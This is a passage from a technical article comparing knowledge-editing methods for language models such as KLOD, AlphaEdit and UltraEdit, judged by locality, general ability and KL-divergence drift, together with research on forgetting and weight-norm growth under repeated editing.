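We chose the numbers in our earlier examples to show that measures of change can disagree. Jeong and colleagues scored the same edited models by locality, general ability and KL divergence, and these measures often disagreed on real edits too. Of the measures other researchers tested, KL divergence best predicted the abilities a model loses in training, and distance between weights did much worse.

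### Six methods on one model

The table combines two sets of results for Llama3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 CounterFact edits. Of the two methods not described earlier, UltraEdit calculates its weight changes with linear algebra, without training, and OVERTONE trains like LocFT-BF but adjusts the loss for tokens that the model has already learned well.

| Method | Reliability | Locality | General ability | Drift, prompt | Drift, answer |
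|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.87 | 100 | 62.11 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 15.42 | 1.00 | 17.52 | 15.143 | 13.911 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 15.80 | 25.46 | 3.535 | 4.809 |
| UltraEdit | 35.85 | 6.38 | 60.80 | 3.218 | 4.521 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 1.87 | 41.92 | 2.481 | 10.135 |
| OVERTONE | 99.80 | 1.83 | 42.51 | 2.378 | 9.729 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 44.75 | 60.77 | 0.135 | 1.126 |

Jeong and colleagues measure locality on each token of the answer, using the model's top prediction for that token. General ability is the average score on five tests, which cover school mathematics, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation.

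The drift columns give the average KL divergence, in nats, from the old model to the edited one on the unrelated prompts. The first column covers positions where the model predicts the next word of the prompt, and the second covers those where it predicts the answer. A divergence of D means the tokens the old model favoured are now less likely by a typical factor of eᴰ. At the answer positions, this factor is about 3 for KLOD, 92 for UltraEdit and 25,000 for LocFT-BF.

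KLOD changed the model least by every measure except general ability, where UltraEdit leads by 0.03 points. ROME changed it most by every measure. The other four methods rank in a different order on each measure. By locality, AlphaEdit changed the model least of these four, followed by UltraEdit, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE. By drift on the prompt, that order is reversed.

UltraEdit drifted slightly less than AlphaEdit and kept far more general ability, but it preserved fewer than half as many unrelated answers. This is possible because locality, the measure of preserved answers, depends only on the top token. If the two most likely answers have probabilities of 52% and 48%, swapping them changes the top answer but gives a divergence of 0.003 nats. Moving them to 99% and 1% keeps the top answer but gives a divergence of 1.5 nats.

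UltraEdit may also have kept more general ability because it edited less successfully. It installed only 36% of the new answers, compared with 80% for AlphaEdit. Jeong and colleagues also report an average of reliability, generalization, locality and general ability, which they offer only as a descriptive summary. By that average, leaving the model unedited (41.04) is better than editing it with UltraEdit (30.46).

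LocFT-BF drifted less than UltraEdit on the prompt but more than twice as much at the answer. If we combined the two columns into one average over tokens, the ranking would depend on prompt length. UltraEdit would have the smaller drift with up to seven prompt positions per answer token, and LocFT-BF with eight or more. Eight is an ordinary length for a prompt with a one-word answer.

### Equal divergence for opposite reasons

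On the edited prompts, the divergence at the new answer is nearly the same for KLOD (4.94 nats) and UltraEdit (4.96 nats). KLOD mostly raised the new answer's probability, while UltraEdit mostly changed the proportions of the other tokens. By the chain rule, changes in those proportions account for at most 0.15 nats of KLOD's divergence and about 4.65 nats of UltraEdit's.

KLOD also raised the new answers further than its threshold requires. Raising an answer from near zero to a probability of 0.85 gives a divergence of about 1.9 nats. In KLOD's edits, the rise accounts for about 4.8 nats, so the new answers must typically have ended above 0.99.

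### Seeds, settings and another model

Jeong and colleagues repeated three of the methods with three random seeds, keeping the same 3,000 edits. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 46.76 ± 1.01 | 46.51 ± 1.98 |
| LocFT-BF | 56.83 ± 0.95 | 1.89 ± 0.18 |
| OVERTONE | 57.56 ± 0.90 | 1.77 ± 0.05 |

KLOD's higher locality and lower generalization are therefore not due to chance in training. The AlphaEdit and UltraEdit runs were not repeated, so we can't tell whether the small difference in drift between them would persist.

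KLOD's lower generalization also depends on its settings. Raising the probability threshold from 0.85 to almost 1 increased generalization from 47.37 to 62.35 and reduced locality from 44.75 to 19.48. At the higher threshold, KLOD did better than LocFT-BF on both measures.

On another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD still had the highest locality (29.45, compared with 12.92 for UltraEdit) and the lowest drift at unrelated answers. But UltraEdit drifted less on unrelated prompts (0.188 nats compared with 0.261) and kept more general ability (a score of 54.39 compared with 50.48). KLOD generalized better than LocFT-BF, scoring 68.10 compared with 55.20.

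### What the ablations separate

Jeong and colleagues removed KLOD's penalties on the prompt and on the other tokens in turn, again using Llama3 and CounterFact.

| Version | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| Without the prompt penalty | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 |
| Without the other-token penalty | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 |
| Without either | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 |

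Either penalty alone preserves general ability, but locality depends mostly on the penalty for other tokens. Testing only general ability would show no difference between the first three versions, although one of them keeps fewer than a tenth of the unrelated answers.

The penalties contribute more equally on ZsRE, where locality is 86.47 with both, 81 to 82 with only one and 50.93 with neither. General ability stays between 60.9 and 61.8 in all four versions. LocFT-BF also barely changed general ability on ZsRE (62.11 before editing, 62.10 after), although it changed almost half of the unrelated answers.

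### Which measure predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure of change that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods taught it the new task equally well, it forgot less with reinforcement learning.

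To compare many measures, they first trained a much smaller network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so very different output distributions could all be fully accurate. They then continued training on digits alone and measured how much accuracy the network lost on clothing. Varying the training settings gave about 500 runs per method.

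For each measure, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting accounted for by a quadratic curve fitted to the results.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new to old | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm of the change | 0.58 |
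| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on digits, but it predicted how much performance the models lost on clothing. This is encouraging for editors who can't list everything they want to protect.

The Fisher-weighted distance did no better than the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the weight change can stretch an input. This is surprising because the Fisher weighting was computed from inputs for the old task, so for small changes the distance should approximate the divergence on those inputs. The changes may have been too large for the approximation to hold.

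Another experiment suggests that the relation between forgetting and KL divergence is more than a correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues found the fully accurate distribution of digit labels closest to the old model's outputs, then trained the network on labels drawn from it. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

They also checked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Many weights appeared unchanged only because the number format, bfloat16, rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, performance was the same, but the weights no longer appeared unchanged. A count of changed weights therefore depends on the number format.

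The evidence from language models is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.71 and attribute the lower value to noise in their estimates. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several models, methods and datasets (an R² of 0.27 for a straight line), and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

The relation also doesn't hold across Jeong and colleagues' edited models, if we treat the edited prompts as the new task. AlphaEdit had a lower divergence at the new answers than LocFT-BF (8.4 nats versus 15.9) but lost more general ability. These are single runs of methods that edit different layers, so they don't refute the relation for ordinary training, but they are a reason to be cautious about using it to rank editing methods.

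### Growing weights under repeated editing

Several studies have tracked the Euclidean norm of the edited weight matrices. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with each of four methods, including ROME and MEMIT. The norm rose throughout, while GPT2-XL's scores on eight general tests fell.

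The same researchers also found norm growth in ordinary fine-tuning and continued pretraining of Llama-2 7B, but they consider it harmless there. They suggest this is because all the matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges only a few.

In a follow-up paper, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B. The norm of the edited matrices doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT, which means that MEMIT moved the weights by at least nine times their original norm. After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the combined length of all the layers' output vectors, so they outweighed the rest of the network.

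Yet the models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit passed almost the same share of neighbourhood prompts, 51.3% and 52.9%. The test compares only two answers, so a model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt would pass about half the time. MEMIT's model also ranked the new answer higher on only 49.7% of the edited prompts, as we would expect from such a model.

The plain distance between weights can still help control damage. Adding a penalty to MEMIT on the squared distance from the original weights raised the share of successful edits from 49.7% to 85.7% and the share of neighbourhood prompts passed from 51.3% to 58.5%. The penalty helped AlphaEdit much less.

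Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth accelerates. Suppose an edit makes the smallest change, by the plain norm, that turns a layer's output for input k from v into v′. The squared norm of the weight matrix then rises by

(‖v′‖² − ‖v‖²) / ‖k‖².

They found that editing methods choose longer vectors v′ as the matrix grows, so each edit makes the next one larger and growth is roughly exponential. To counter this, they rescaled each v′ to the length typical for the unedited model. This postponed the collapse of editing performance from 400 edits to 1,500 for MEMIT, and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 for AlphaEdit.

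A model can change a lot while the norm stays stable. The squared size of the edit is ‖v′ − v‖² / ‖k‖², which can be large even when v and v′ have the same length. With the rescaling, Llama3-8B still gave 98% of the new answers after 20,877 edits, but the share of neighbourhood prompts it passed had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%.

### From thousands of edits to one

Rescaling makes little difference to a single edit. Liu and colleagues also made 1,000 separate edits, each starting from the original model. Rescaling changed the average scores for success, generalization and neighbouring facts by less than two points for MEMIT and less than three for AlphaEdit. A quantity that largely determines how long a model keeps working under repeated editing may therefore be almost no help in judging which of two single edits is smaller.

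The other comparisons have the same limitation, because they rank methods after thousands of edits or a whole course of training rather than comparing two ways of making the same edit. If one edit to Ana's citizenship leaves Ben Portuguese and another makes him Brazilian, we would expect both edited models to do equally well at school mathematics.

Measures of change have uses besides predicting lost abilities. Someone who wants to avoid ruining a model has good reason to monitor KL divergence, but getting the model to draw the right conclusions from an edit requires knowing which answers should change, such as the one about Ben's citizenship if he and Ana are teammates.
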